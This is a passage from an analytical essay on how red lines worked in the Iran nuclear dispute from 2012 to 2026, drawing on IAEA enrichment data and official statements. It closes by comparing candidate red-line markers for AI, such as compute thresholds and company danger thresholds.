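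Netanyahu's position had a different weakness, since nobody agrees on what counts as a capability. Hymans and Gratias quote one definition, the ability to build a bomb "in a few weeks". Levite and Dalton use three to six months to define a "threshold" state, one that has come close to a bomb without building it. Brewer writes that the term has no agreed definition. To threaten force, Israel had to define "capability" in kilograms, which made the line precise but left Iran other ways to approach a bomb.

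Obama's line was not fully precise either. *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon or specifies what evidence would show that a state was trying to make one. An American president who accused Iran of crossing the line before any nuclear test would probably have faced an argument over whether Iran's collection of parts amounted to a weapon.

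Lebovic thinks both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. He notes that Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran, but nobody threatens to bomb them. Governments decide whom to threaten by judging intentions, then debate the choice as if it were technical. He compares this to the Cold War, when American hawks and doves argued for years over Soviet missile numbers. The argument faded when the Soviet Union accepted inspections and arms cuts that changed the hawks' view of its aims, though its nuclear forces had changed little. He explains persuasively why Iran faces threats that Japan does not, but anyone threatening Iran still has to set a limit that Iran could be seen to obey.

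Lebovic's warning about reading intentions from behaviour applies most directly to expelling inspectors. Everyone can see when inspectors have to leave, but the reason may be much less clear. Some hawks would treat a refusal to cooperate as the trigger for an attack, because it seems to prove bad intent. Lebovic cites the American intelligence estimate of 2002, in which analysts with little access to Iraq exaggerated the threat and wrongly concluded that the country still had large stocks of banned weapons.

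### The case for declaring a line anyway

Supporters of red lines accept many of these faults but still think a line is worth announcing. In *Defining Our Red Lines*, Singh (2012) argued that a line need not lead automatically to war and could help diplomacy. Iran had expanded its programme carefully to avoid open conflict with the West, so he thought its leaders would take a clear warning seriously.

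JINSA made a similar case in August 2024, when Iran was much closer to a bomb. It recommended a public line that was "firm but not overly precise". Iran should know what was unacceptable, but the wording should not seem to permit everything else or leave an obvious loophole. American leaders should also set more exact limits in private, to stop themselves from gradually accepting what they had once ruled out. The public line should leave them enough time to detect a violation and respond.

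JINSA's possible triggers included enrichment to 90 percent, work on detonators, newly discovered secret sites and the expulsion of inspectors. Combining several of them would close many of the gaps in the table. For example, a state that kept enrichment at 60 percent while it worked on a warhead could no longer assume it was safe.

But vagueness also weakens the assurance that Iran can avoid an attack by complying. JINSA wanted to tell Iran what was forbidden without giving it a safe limit, and those aims conflict.

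JINSA also set demanding conditions for making the threat believable. The United States should first show it was willing to act by using force against other Iranian provocations, and only then declare a line. Ideally, Congress would authorise an attack in advance. JINSA warned that if Iran crossed the line and nothing happened, the damage would be worse than after Obama's warning to Syria. It also recognised that Iran could wait to cross the line until American or Israeli forces were busy with another war.

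## Declaring the line: Netanyahu's bomb diagram of 2012

Benjamin Netanyahu declared a red line at the United Nations General Assembly on 27 September 2012 without any of that preparation. President Obama had already refused to set one with him, and the Israeli public and military had objected when he talked of attacking Iran alone. He brought a drawing of a round bomb with a lit fuse and, partway through his speech, drew a line across it with a red marker.

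### Three stages and two kinds of 90 percent

Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, divided the route to a bomb into three stages: enriching enough uranium to a low level (in practice, up to 5 percent), then enough to a medium level (about 20 percent), then enough to a high level (about 90 percent) for a first bomb. He said Iran had finished the first stage, which put it "70% of the way there", and was well into the second. At its current rate, it would finish the second stage by the next spring, or by summer at the latest, and would then need only a few months, possibly a few weeks, to have enough uranium for a bomb. He put the red line "before Iran completes the second stage".

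The 70 and 90 percent marks on the drawing showed how much of the enrichment work was complete. A listener who took the 90 for an enrichment level would have thought that Israel was willing to wait until Iran made weapons-grade uranium, a stage later than Netanyahu meant. Naharnet's *Netanyahu 'Red Line' Demand Hardens Iran Nuclear Showdown*, a report from the news agency AFP, mentioned the "90 percent line" on the diagram and, in the next paragraph, "the 90 percent needed for a bomb", without explaining that these were different measures. Arms Control Wonk complained that most journalists had reported the confusion or smirked at the artwork without trying to work out the message.

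Netanyahu also didn't specify a weight of uranium, and inspectors can't check a "stage". The Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, put the line at about 260 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. American analysts usually said 250 kilograms, and some Israeli officials said 240.

These are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two-thirds uranium, so 250 kilograms of gas at just under 20 percent holds about 33 kilograms of U-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms, and the rest allows for U-235 that the centrifuges leave in the waste. The size of this allowance is a matter of judgement. If Iran could have kept the waste down to 0.4 percent U-235, about 190 kilograms of gas would have been enough.

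It was also unclear which uranium counted. Ben Yishai wrote that Iran had amassed about 200 kilograms, which is close to everything it had ever produced at that level. Less than half of this was still gas, because Iran had set most of the rest aside to make reactor fuel. Iran was three quarters of the way to the line if all of it counted, but little more than a third of the way if only the gas did.

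### Why he chose enrichment

Netanyahu compared enriched uranium to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. Enriching the uranium takes many years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which he called "visible" and "still vulnerable". Iran could make the detonator in under a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom, and assemble the weapon somewhere just as small. He thought it mattered less when Iran would get the bomb than when it would become impossible to stop. He believed that would happen once Iran had the enriched uranium and moved the remaining work to places that nobody could find.

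Events at Parchin, an Iranian military site, support him on this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012) reports that member states had told the agency that Iran installed a large vessel there in 2000 for experiments with explosives. The agency did not identify the location until March 2011. After it asked to visit, satellite images showed that Iran had demolished five nearby buildings and scraped away soil over a wide area. Iran called the allegation of nuclear work "baseless". *Prime Minister Netanyahu's Red Line on Iran*, a defence of the speech from the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli policy institute, contrasts Parchin with the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors could enter.

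An enrichment plant is easier to find than a workshop, but one of Netanyahu's own examples weakens the argument. To show that intelligence agencies miss things, he recalled that for over two years they had not known about "a huge nuclear enrichment plant under a mountain". A line based on the stock that inspectors could weigh would not have covered uranium from another hidden plant.

Netanyahu also made the broader claim that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war", but his historical examples vary in quality. Nobody can test his belief that clearer warnings would have stopped Hitler in the 1930s or Saddam Hussein in 1990. The Cuban missile crisis is an awkward example because President Kennedy publicly warned against offensive missiles in Cuba in September 1962 and the Soviet deployment went ahead anyway. The best example is from early 2012, when Iran threatened to close the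 Strait of Hormuz, the United States warned it not to, and Iran left the strait open. But closing a strait is a single, immediately visible act, and Iran could comply with the warning by doing nothing, whereas staying behind Netanyahu's line required it to limit its ongoing uranium enrichment.

He also offered Iran little in return for complying. He expected Iran to "back down", which would leave more time for sanctions and diplomacy to make it dismantle its programme altogether. Staying behind the line would therefore postpone an attack but not end the pressure.

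### Washington's refusal

Netanyahu did not say what would happen if Iran crossed the line, or who would act. PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) interpreted the speech as a message to Washington as well as Tehran that Israel would not attack before the American election in November, but would attack if Iran continued its nuclear program for another nine months and the United States did not strike.

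According to PBS, Netanyahu had wanted Obama to give this speech. Obama refused in an hour-long phone call two weeks before it. He and his advisers thought a red line would commit the United States to war at a time of the adversary's choosing. An unnamed official added that wherever the line was, Iran would learn that "they can go right up to it without any risk at all".

Obama, however, also had a red line, which was an Iranian nuclear weapon. Two days before Netanyahu spoke, he told the General Assembly that the United States would "do what we must" to prevent Iran from getting one. The official's objection applies even more strongly to this line, because it would let Iran go much further than a limit of 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

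The refusal meant that the threat depended on Israel alone. PBS pointed out that if the next American president did not follow Netanyahu's timetable, Netanyahu would have to carry out the threat or "very publicly back down". After the speech, the foreign ministers of the six powers negotiating with Iran called on it to act urgently but set no limit. Iran's deputy ambassador warned that his country would "retaliate with full force" against any attack.

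### Would an attack at the line have hastened a bomb?

*Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline* (Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport, 2012) called the line a tripwire for a war that would probably lead Iran to pursue a bomb openly. The United States and the other negotiating powers believed that Iran's leaders had not decided to build one. Bombing would destroy centrifuges, which Iran could replace, and might convince its leaders to build a bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk, Iran's own indecision was probably delaying a bomb for longer than a strike would. This judgement depended on how a few Iranian leaders would react, and in 2012 there was little evidence to test it.

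Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, objected that Netanyahu had drawn the line too early. In Haaretz's *Did Bibi's bomb bomb?*, he agreed with Netanyahu about how much of the work each stage takes. But he argued that to make a bomb from its uranium enriched to 20 percent, Iran would have to expel the inspectors, finish enriching, convert the uranium to metal, assemble a weapon and test it. Expelling the inspectors would give Israel and the United States a good justification for acting and several months to do so. He expected Iran to wait until it had enough uranium for about six bombs, which would take at least two more years.

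Singh was less confident about those months. He worried that breakout time might become too short for a military response, and that Iran would hide the weapons-grade uranium as soon as it had made it. He still thought red lines helped diplomacy, but he thought one was not enough, because Iran could get around Netanyahu's in several ways. It could make small batches of more highly enriched uranium without first stockpiling 250 kilograms at 20 percent, and an Iranian legislator had already talked of enriching to 60 percent for submarines. It could collect low-enriched uranium while it developed better centrifuges. Or it could restrict inspectors in steps too small to rally other governments against it. Iran did all three between 2019 and 2022.

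The critics focused mainly on what would happen if Israel carried out its threat, while Singh considered how Iran would respond if it believed the threat. A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would be a mistake, provided the other side gives way. But if Iran's leaders could also see that an attack might backfire on Israel, they had reason to doubt that Israel would attack.

### Iran's stock after the speech

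The table gives Iran's uranium enriched to 20 percent, in kilograms of gas. The figures come from the IAEA's reports of August and November 2012 and May, August and November 2013. Those for February 2013 come from *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Davenport, 2013). Iran also diluted 1.6 kilograms.

| IAEA report | Produced so far | Sent for conversion to oxide | Left as gas |
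|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| November 2012 | 232.8 | 96.3 | 134.9 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 111 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 140.8 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.1 | 185.8 |
| November 2013 | 410.4 | 213.5 | about 196 |

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium gas never reached 240 kilograms. Its total production passed 260 kilograms by February 2013 and Israel did not attack, so the line worked only as a limit on the gas stockpile.

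Production hardly changed after the speech. Iran made between 38 and 49 kilograms from one report to the next throughout the period. The stock grew more slowly because Iran converted some of the gas into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. Centrifuges can't enrich oxide, and turning it back into gas takes time. If Iran had sent no more gas for conversion after August 2012, it would have had at least 226 kilograms of gas in May 2013 and 275 in August, more than any version of the line allowed. Netanyahu's forecast of spring or summer was therefore about right for production, but he wrongly assumed that conversion would stop, as Kimball and colleagues pointed out at the time.

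### Why the stock levelled off

The case for deterrence rests on the timing of the conversion. Iran fed about 28 kilograms into conversion between the November and February reports, another 30 by May and another 44 by August. The pace increased as the stock neared the line, as one would expect if the government was watching the limit. Singh had described this possibility in October 2012, writing that Iran could "dial" its stock forward or back to control the pace of the confrontation.

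Iran had begun converting gas on 17 December 2011, nine months before the speech. *Moscow talks leave both parties frustrated*, an analysis by the nuclear policy research group BASIC, reports that Iran had converted a third of its 20 percent uranium by May 2012. Arms Control Wonk notes that the stock of gas fell slightly between May and August 2012, although Iran produced another 43.8 kilograms in that time.

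The fall in Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium depends on how one counts. In August 2012 the IAEA listed 96.3 kilograms as sent for conversion, but Iran had fed only 71.25 kilograms into the process. By 2013 the agency was counting gas as part of the stock until Iran fed it in. On that basis the stock was about 117 kilograms in August 2012 and 149 in November, and it may not have fallen before the speech. Either way, Iran was turning a large part of its 20 percent uranium into oxide before Netanyahu drew his line.

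Iran's first move afterwards does not look like the result of deterrence either. It declared that it converted nothing between 27 September, the day of the speech, and 10 November, and its stock of gas grew by more than 30 kilograms between the two reports by either method of counting. The pause in conversion may have had nothing to do with Netanyahu, since inspectors checked the plant's inventory on 29 September. Iran also had little reason to hurry, because it was still about 100 kilograms below the line.

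Iran said it needed 20 percent uranium to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. By November 2013 it had made 23 fuel assemblies and sent 20 of them to the reactor. By the weights in the IAEA's report, though, the assemblies held only about 29 of the 88 kilograms of uranium that Iran had turned into oxide. Allison wrote in October 2012 that Iran had already produced enough for at least six years, and the Jerusalem Center cites the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation as saying seven or more. The reactor explains why Iran had a conversion plant, but not why it went on making 20 percent uranium at the same rate for another year or converted so much more than it used.

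Sanctions and talks may also explain the slowdown. Netanyahu himself said that sanctions had hit Iran's economy hard, and new negotiations were due to begin in Kazakhstan in February 2013, so Iran had good reason not to provoke a crisis. The election of a new president, Hassan Rouhani, cannot have started the slowdown, because he took office in August 2013 and the growth of the stock of 20 percent gas had already fallen to 4 kilograms between the May and August reports. After he took office, Iran almost stopped installing centrifuges that autumn, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013). The stock grew a little faster, because Iran had shut down conversion for maintenance and an inventory check.

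Fear of an attack probably influenced how much gas Iran converted in 2013, and its leaders could tell from the line roughly how large a stock was too large. But a government that only wanted to protect the talks would also have kept its stock below one bomb's worth, so the IAEA's figures don't show how much each motive mattered.

Whatever the motive, Iran held back only on the measure Netanyahu had singled out. Between August 2012 and November 2013, the number of centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz rose from about 9,400 to more than 16,000, though many were not yet running. The new machines included 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m model. Iran's stock of gas enriched to 5 percent or less reached 7,154 kilograms, enough for more than five bombs if Iran enriched it further.

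### The interim deal

On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers agreed on an interim deal, which took effect on 20 January 2014. The IAEA (2014) confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. Iran also promised to dilute or convert all its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent within six months, and it had none left by November 2014.

Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". Allison (2013) replied in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* that Netanyahu should have welcomed it by his own measure, because it would reduce the stock he had warned about to zero. Allison is right about the measure. But Netanyahu had presented the line as a way to gain time until Iran dismantled the whole programme, and the deal left Iran with its centrifuges and tons of low-enriched uranium. Israel might fight if Iran crossed the line, but it wanted more from Iran than staying below it. To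 Tehran, the assurance behind the threat must have looked weak, since Iran had agreed to give up the material the line was about and Israel's prime minister still objected.

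## Using the markers to justify force: June 2025 and February 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Iran then had far more enriched uranium than when Netanyahu drew his red line in 2012, but inspectors had never reported it enriching uranium to 90 percent. Eight months later, Israel and the United States attacked together, when Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium.

### Iran's programme in June 2025

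IAEA inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June, when the plant was enriching uranium to 5, 20 and 60 percent. On 11 June they visited the pilot plant at Natanz, which was enriching to 5 and 60 percent. They had last been in the main Natanz plant on 27 May, when it was making nothing above 5 percent. They saw no sign at the declared plants that Iran had enriched uranium to 90 percent, though it could have had a secret plant or changed its operations after they left.

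Iran's enrichment programme was growing fast at levels below 90 percent. The agency estimated that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by 32.3 kilograms in the four weeks before the attack, to 440.9 kilograms. At that pace Iran was adding a bomb's worth about every five weeks. The stock at 20 percent fell by 90.4 kilograms over the same period, probably because Iran was enriching it further.

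The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and could probably have built warheads within six months. According to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025), US intelligence estimated at the start of 2025 that Iran would need at least a year to build a warhead that would fit on a ballistic missile. American analysts also thought that Iran had not made a final decision to build a weapon. That June, in Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*, Grossi confirmed that Iran had material for several warheads but said he had no "tangible proof" of a plan to make one.

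### The lines in force that spring

The American line was far below 90 percent. On 18 May Witkoff called enrichment "one very, very clear red line" and said the United States could not allow "even 1%" of an enrichment capability, according to Reuters' *Trump envoy Witkoff cites US 'red line' with Iran against uranium enrichment* (2025). The Times of Israel pointed out that he had indicated earlier that year that some enrichment would be acceptable.

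Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006, so it could comply only by shutting down its plants. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and after Israel attacked he said that it was day 61.

Israel had no public numerical limit in force, and Iran had passed Netanyahu's old one years before. Most outsiders expected an attack if Iran enriched uranium to 90 percent. JINSA judged that Iran could add to its stock below that level at little risk, but this turned out to be wrong.

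### What Israel and the United States said

On the day of the attack, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Operation Rising Lion* that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. This fits the 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent in the IAEA's previous report. He added that Iran had recently taken steps "to weaponize this enriched uranium" and could have a bomb within a year, or within a few months. He did not claim that Iran had enriched uranium to 90 percent.

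Israel's letter to the Security Council relied even more on claims of weapons work. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's ambassador, Danon, and foreign minister, Sa’ar (2025), called the threat "existential and imminent" and cited a "critical development" in a covert weapons programme and a plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years. They mentioned enrichment only briefly and gave no enrichment percentage or weight of uranium.

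The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), it told the Security Council that it was defending Israel, and complained that Iran had refused to stop enriching "beyond the threshold needed for peaceful, civilian power generation". The United States gave no figure for that threshold, but the usual 5 percent limit would have allowed enrichment that Witkoff had ruled out five weeks earlier. Iran would have struggled to tell from these statements how much enrichment, if any, it could do without being attacked.

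### How Israel chose June

The alleged weapons work is the best candidate for a new event that forced Israel to act, but accounts of it differ. According to *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025), published in the Australian university magazine Monash Lens, Israel intercepted proof that Iran had obtained trigger components and carried out successful weaponisation experiments. Israel regarded this as the "point of no return".

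*Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, found weaker evidence. Israel and the United States had learned in 2024 that Iranian scientists were returning to weapons research. Israel believed the work included a detonation device, plastic explosives and experiments on neutron radiation, but American officials who saw its intelligence in 2025 found nothing startlingly new. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there was never a "smoking gun", and Israeli officials acknowledged that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a bomb. This account is more convincing, partly because some of its sources supported the attack and had reason to make the evidence sound stronger.

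Israel began preparing well before June 2025. In October 2024 it destroyed much of Iran's air defences and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was Iran's main ally. Netanyahu then ordered the armed forces to prepare a strike. According to Ynet, he later said that he had given the order in November and had planned to attack in late April. By March 2025, senior officials were saying privately that Israel would strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States, because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. Trump's decision to open talks delayed the attack.

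The deadline therefore came more from Iran's air defences than from its uranium. But one Israeli official gave Shih and colleagues a reason that concerned the uranium. He said Iran might break out without Israel noticing and added, "There is no safety zone left." With breakout time down to days, this is a good reason not to wait for 90 percent enrichment. It doesn't explain why Israel attacked in 2025 rather than earlier, because American officials had estimated breakout time at as little as a week since 2022.

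### "A week away"

On 19 February 2026, as American forces gathered in the region, Trump gave Iran ten days to reach a deal. Two days later Witkoff said on Fox News that Iran was "probably a week away from having industrial grade bomb making material".

Sherman (2026), a reporter at the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, asked specialists about the claim. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute said it probably arose because Iran, with the centrifuges it used to operate, could have enriched one bomb's worth of its 60 percent uranium to weapons-grade in a few days. Brendan Green of the University of Cincinnati thought a week was a reasonable estimate if Iran had both the uranium and enough centrifuges, but did not know whether it did. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association expected it to take months. Albright, who had warned for years about Iran's short breakout times, thought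 the programme was "essentially on hold".

The estimate had been sound in May 2025, but the June strikes had undermined both of Green's conditions. The 60 percent uranium was probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan, and the plants at Natanz and Fordow were not running. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS told Sherman that satellite images suggested activity had resumed at two of the three bombed sites, but in the analysis he co-wrote for CSIS after the war began, he judged that Iran had made no significant effort to restore them. Iran may well have had centrifuges hidden elsewhere, as Singh thought likely, but Witkoff offered no evidence that it could bring them and the uranium together within a week.

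American officials kept using the estimate after the attack began on 28 February. According to Abdalla's *Why the US decided to attack Iran*, one official told journalists that day that Iran's roughly 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent was a week from reaching 90 percent. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had "a nuclear weapon" within two weeks. He was describing a finished bomb rather than the enriched uranium for one, and before the first bombing even Israel had estimated that a bomb was months away.

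Two weeks later his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, contradicted him in written testimony, saying that the June strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (Time, 2026). She was less categorical when she spoke to the senators, telling them that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and "maintained intention" to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published that month, gave no indication that Iran had decided to build a weapon or restart the work needed for one. Grossi said "no" when asked on CNN whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb.

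The choice of targets also makes it hard to believe that the uranium was the urgent problem. Dunlop (2026) noted in *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran* that the American military named no nuclear sites among the targets it hit on the first day. A government that expected Iran to start enriching within days would probably have bombed the tunnel entrances at Isfahan again at once, even though few good nuclear targets remained and the tunnels themselves were too deep for the largest American bombs. An official at the 28 February briefing in effect conceded that the uranium was not the urgent problem when he said that nuclear weapons were Iran's ultimate ambition but that its conventional missiles were the threat "in the short term".

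### The demand for zero enrichment

American and Iranian negotiators met on 6, 17 and 26 February, with Oman mediating. The United States wanted Iran to end enrichment, dismantle its main nuclear sites and give up its enriched uranium. Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then resume at up to 20 percent to fuel research reactors. It also offered to accept broad inspections, dilute its 60 percent uranium and keep no stock of enriched gas. Oman's foreign minister, Badr Al Busaidi, thought this last promise had "cracked" the problem, because a country must accumulate enriched uranium to build a bomb from it.

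The American negotiators gave reporters a different view on 3 March. According to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026), they said Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, had opened the talks by asserting a right to enrich and saying Iran already had enough uranium for 11 bombs. That number is about right for 440 kilograms. They said he refused their offer of free reactor fuel for research, and they concluded that Iran wanted enrichment for a weapon.

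They also objected that Iran's plan allowed five times as much enrichment as the 2015 agreement, apparently comparing 20 percent with 3.67 percent. Davenport thinks Witkoff paid too much attention to the level, and her criticism is fair, because a higher level shortens breakout only if there is a stock to enrich further, and Iran was offering not to keep one. But she did not consider Iran's proposal adequate as it stood, and the two sides had not discussed in detail how inspectors would check it.

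It is also unclear what the United States was demanding. Araghchi said after the second round that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment, but Witkoff said a few days later that Iran had crossed Trump's zero-enrichment red line. The United States reportedly proposed a long pause followed by a "token" programme, which would still have allowed some enrichment. As far as outsiders could tell, Iran was already enriching nothing, and its offence was refusing to promise never to resume. Inspectors can measure what centrifuges produce, but they cannot measure whether a negotiation has failed, so Trump had to judge that himself.

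Trump decided quickly. His son-in-law Jared Kushner, who was negotiating alongside Witkoff, told him after the third round of talks that they could probably improve on Obama's deal but would need months. The United States and Iran had arranged technical talks for Monday 2 March. The bombing began on Saturday 28 February, a day before Trump's ten-day deadline expired.

In *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*, a Reuters investigation, Banco, Slattery and Lubell explain how the day was chosen. Trump had already approved an attack in principle, and bad weather had ruled out a date a few days earlier, apparently before the third round of talks. Then new intelligence showed that Khamenei would meet his senior aides on Saturday morning, not that night as expected. Netanyahu called Trump and argued that they might never have a better chance to kill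 Khamenei. Trump gave the order on 27 February. Three people briefed on the call believed that it and the intelligence had prompted his final decision.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave another reason. He said Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States had to strike first. Neither explanation depends on how far Iran had enriched its uranium.

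### Imminence in law

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think that a state may also use force against an attack that is about to happen, but only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This standard dates from a British raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. DAWN (2026), a group that campaigns for democracy in the Arab world, argues that the February attack could not meet it because the attack followed weeks of military build-up and three rounds of talks.

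No enrichment level could meet the imminence standard, because a state that reached 90 percent would still have to build a weapon and then decide to use it. Netanyahu estimated in June 2025 that Iran could build a weapon in a few months to a year, which left plenty of time for deliberation.

Israel argued instead that its chance to act was about to disappear, calling June 2025 "the last window of opportunity". In its letter of March 2026, quoted in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), it said that effective intervention would soon "no longer be possible". On this argument, a marker could have legal weight, because a government could try to show that force would stop working once its rival had a certain amount of uranium or had moved its centrifuges deep enough underground. But the attacker decides for itself when its last opportunity has come, and Israel claimed to face another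 one within nine months of the first. It could reply that the first attack had created the extra time.

Galbraith points out that the self-defence argument works only if international law allows self-defence before an attack and the threat meets the traditionally strict criteria for imminence. When the Security Council debated the American bombing in June 2025, only Israel clearly supported it, and several members doubted or denied that it was legal. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the February attack was lawful pre-emptive self-defence.

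Both governments also argued that they were already at war with Iran. A state that attacks during an existing war must still meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, but it does not have to show that a new attack on it is imminent. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called the new attack on Iran "the latest stage" of a continuing conflict and gave no enrichment figure. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote in April that it was reasonable to conclude that the conflict "did not end in the interim", as the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports.

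The legal site Just Security countered by quoting the American defence secretary, who had said in June 2025 that the bombing resulted in a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war". A government that takes credit for ending a war cannot easily use that war to justify bombing eight months later. If other states accept that justification, any two countries that have exchanged fire before could attack each other without claiming that a red line had been crossed.

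### Reactor start-up as a deadline

Israel had twice before bombed another country's nuclear project, and both times it had a clearer deadline. On 7 June 1981 it destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said the reactor would be running by July or September and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over the city. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, again when it believed start-up was near.

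Starting a reactor is a single event, and attacking the reactor afterward is much more dangerous to people nearby. A government therefore has a physical reason to act before start-up, but no similar reason to act before enrichment reaches 60 or 90 percent. Yet in Syria, Israel used start-up only as a private deadline. It issued no public threat, so Syria never had the chance to comply, and it did not admit to the raid until 2018.

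Israel had a good deadline for attacking Osirak, but other governments still found the attack unacceptable. Begin called it "anticipatory self-defense", and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Iran cited that resolution after the attacks of 2025, according to The New Region. Israel's raid in Syria drew much less protest, perhaps because neither country wanted to discuss it.

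### Trigger, justification or restraint

The timing of the two wars does not support the explanation that Iran crossed a marker and its enemies responded. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, had enough material at that level for a bomb by the middle of 2022, and produced particles enriched to close to 84 percent at Fordow by early 2023. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants after any of these steps. It bombed them in June 2025, when the enrichment level had not changed for four years. By February 2026 the programme was less advanced than it had been before the June strikes.

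The size of the 60 percent stock probably contributed to the first attack. It had grown large enough that Iran could enrich to 90 percent very quickly, and Israeli officials no longer trusted that they would detect Iran doing so. These changes were gradual and gave Israel a motive to attack at some point, but it attacked when it did because Iran's defences had been weakened.

Alternatively, leaders may have used the markers to explain attacks they had chosen for other reasons. The table lists the nuclear figures they cited to different audiences.

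| Date | Statement | Audience | Nuclear figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Netanyahu's speech | The public | Uranium for nine bombs |
| 17 June 2025 | Israeli letter | Security Council | None |
| 27 June 2025 | American letter | Security Council | None |
| 21 February 2026 | Witkoff's interview | Television viewers | A week from bomb material |
| 28 February 2026 | Officials' briefing | Journalists | 450 kg at 60 percent, a week from 90 |
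| 4 March 2026 | Trump's remarks | Congressional leaders | Two weeks from a weapon |
| 10 March 2026 | American letter | Security Council | None |

One explanation is that the numbers were meant for voters, journalists and legislators. In the letters, both governments relied instead on Iran's hostility, its missiles and its past attacks. Lawyers had good reason to leave the figures out, since enrichment to 60 percent is also evidence that Iran had stopped short of weapons-grade. This explanation fits 2026 well, when officials repeated an estimate that no longer described Iran's programme and chose the day of the attack based on Khamenei's schedule. It fits 2025 less well, because Netanyahu's figure was accurate and the uranium was a large part of what worried Israel.

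The markers might also have held the attackers back for a decade, by letting them treat anything short of 90 percent, or of a weapon, as tolerable. Israel did show restraint, but other factors could explain it. In Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025), an NPR report, the former Pentagon official Ilan Goldenberg says Washington kept promising to deal with Iran itself if necessary, as long as Israel did not attack. Netanyahu's security chiefs also opposed an attack, and Israel feared retaliation from Hamas, Hezbollah and Syria. By the end of 2024, Israel had badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, and the Syrian government had fallen.

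None of these restraints was a line on the enrichment scale. An uncrossed marker may have helped American officials persuade Israel that there was still time, which was Obama's position in 2012. But once the other restraints were gone, Israel attacked even though Iran had enriched only to 60 percent, not 90. Any restraining effect the marker had depended on American opposition to an attack and on Hezbollah's rockets.

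## Candidate markers for AI: compute, test scores and company thresholds

Governments in the Iranian dispute could all argue about the same scale, the level of uranium enrichment. No government is known to have drawn a comparable line for AI, so the candidate markers come from domestic laws, public tests, companies' safety policies and the milestones AI researchers discuss.

The table applies three of the four tests for a red line to seven candidates. It leaves out the fourth, verification, which depends on what outsiders can see of another country's laboratories and data centres.

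| Possible line | Salient? | Precise? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Yes: a round number already in law | Mostly: governments must agree which computing counts | No, and less so each year as training methods improve |
| Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text | No: one value looks much like the next | Only if everyone measures it on the same text | No: later training can add a lot of ability |
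| A score on a public test | Only at 100 percent | No: the score depends on the set-up | No: a state can decline to take the test |
| A company's own danger threshold | Fairly: it has a name | No: it takes judgement to apply | No: it covers one company |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The name is, the point isn't | No: nobody agrees on a definition | No: narrower systems can be dangerous too |
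| AI research done entirely by AI | Yes: "no people" is a natural endpoint | Partly: people may still supervise or approve | No: research that is nearly automated may be nearly as fast |
| A banned use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Yes: different in kind | Mostly | No: it leaves general progress alone |

### Training compute

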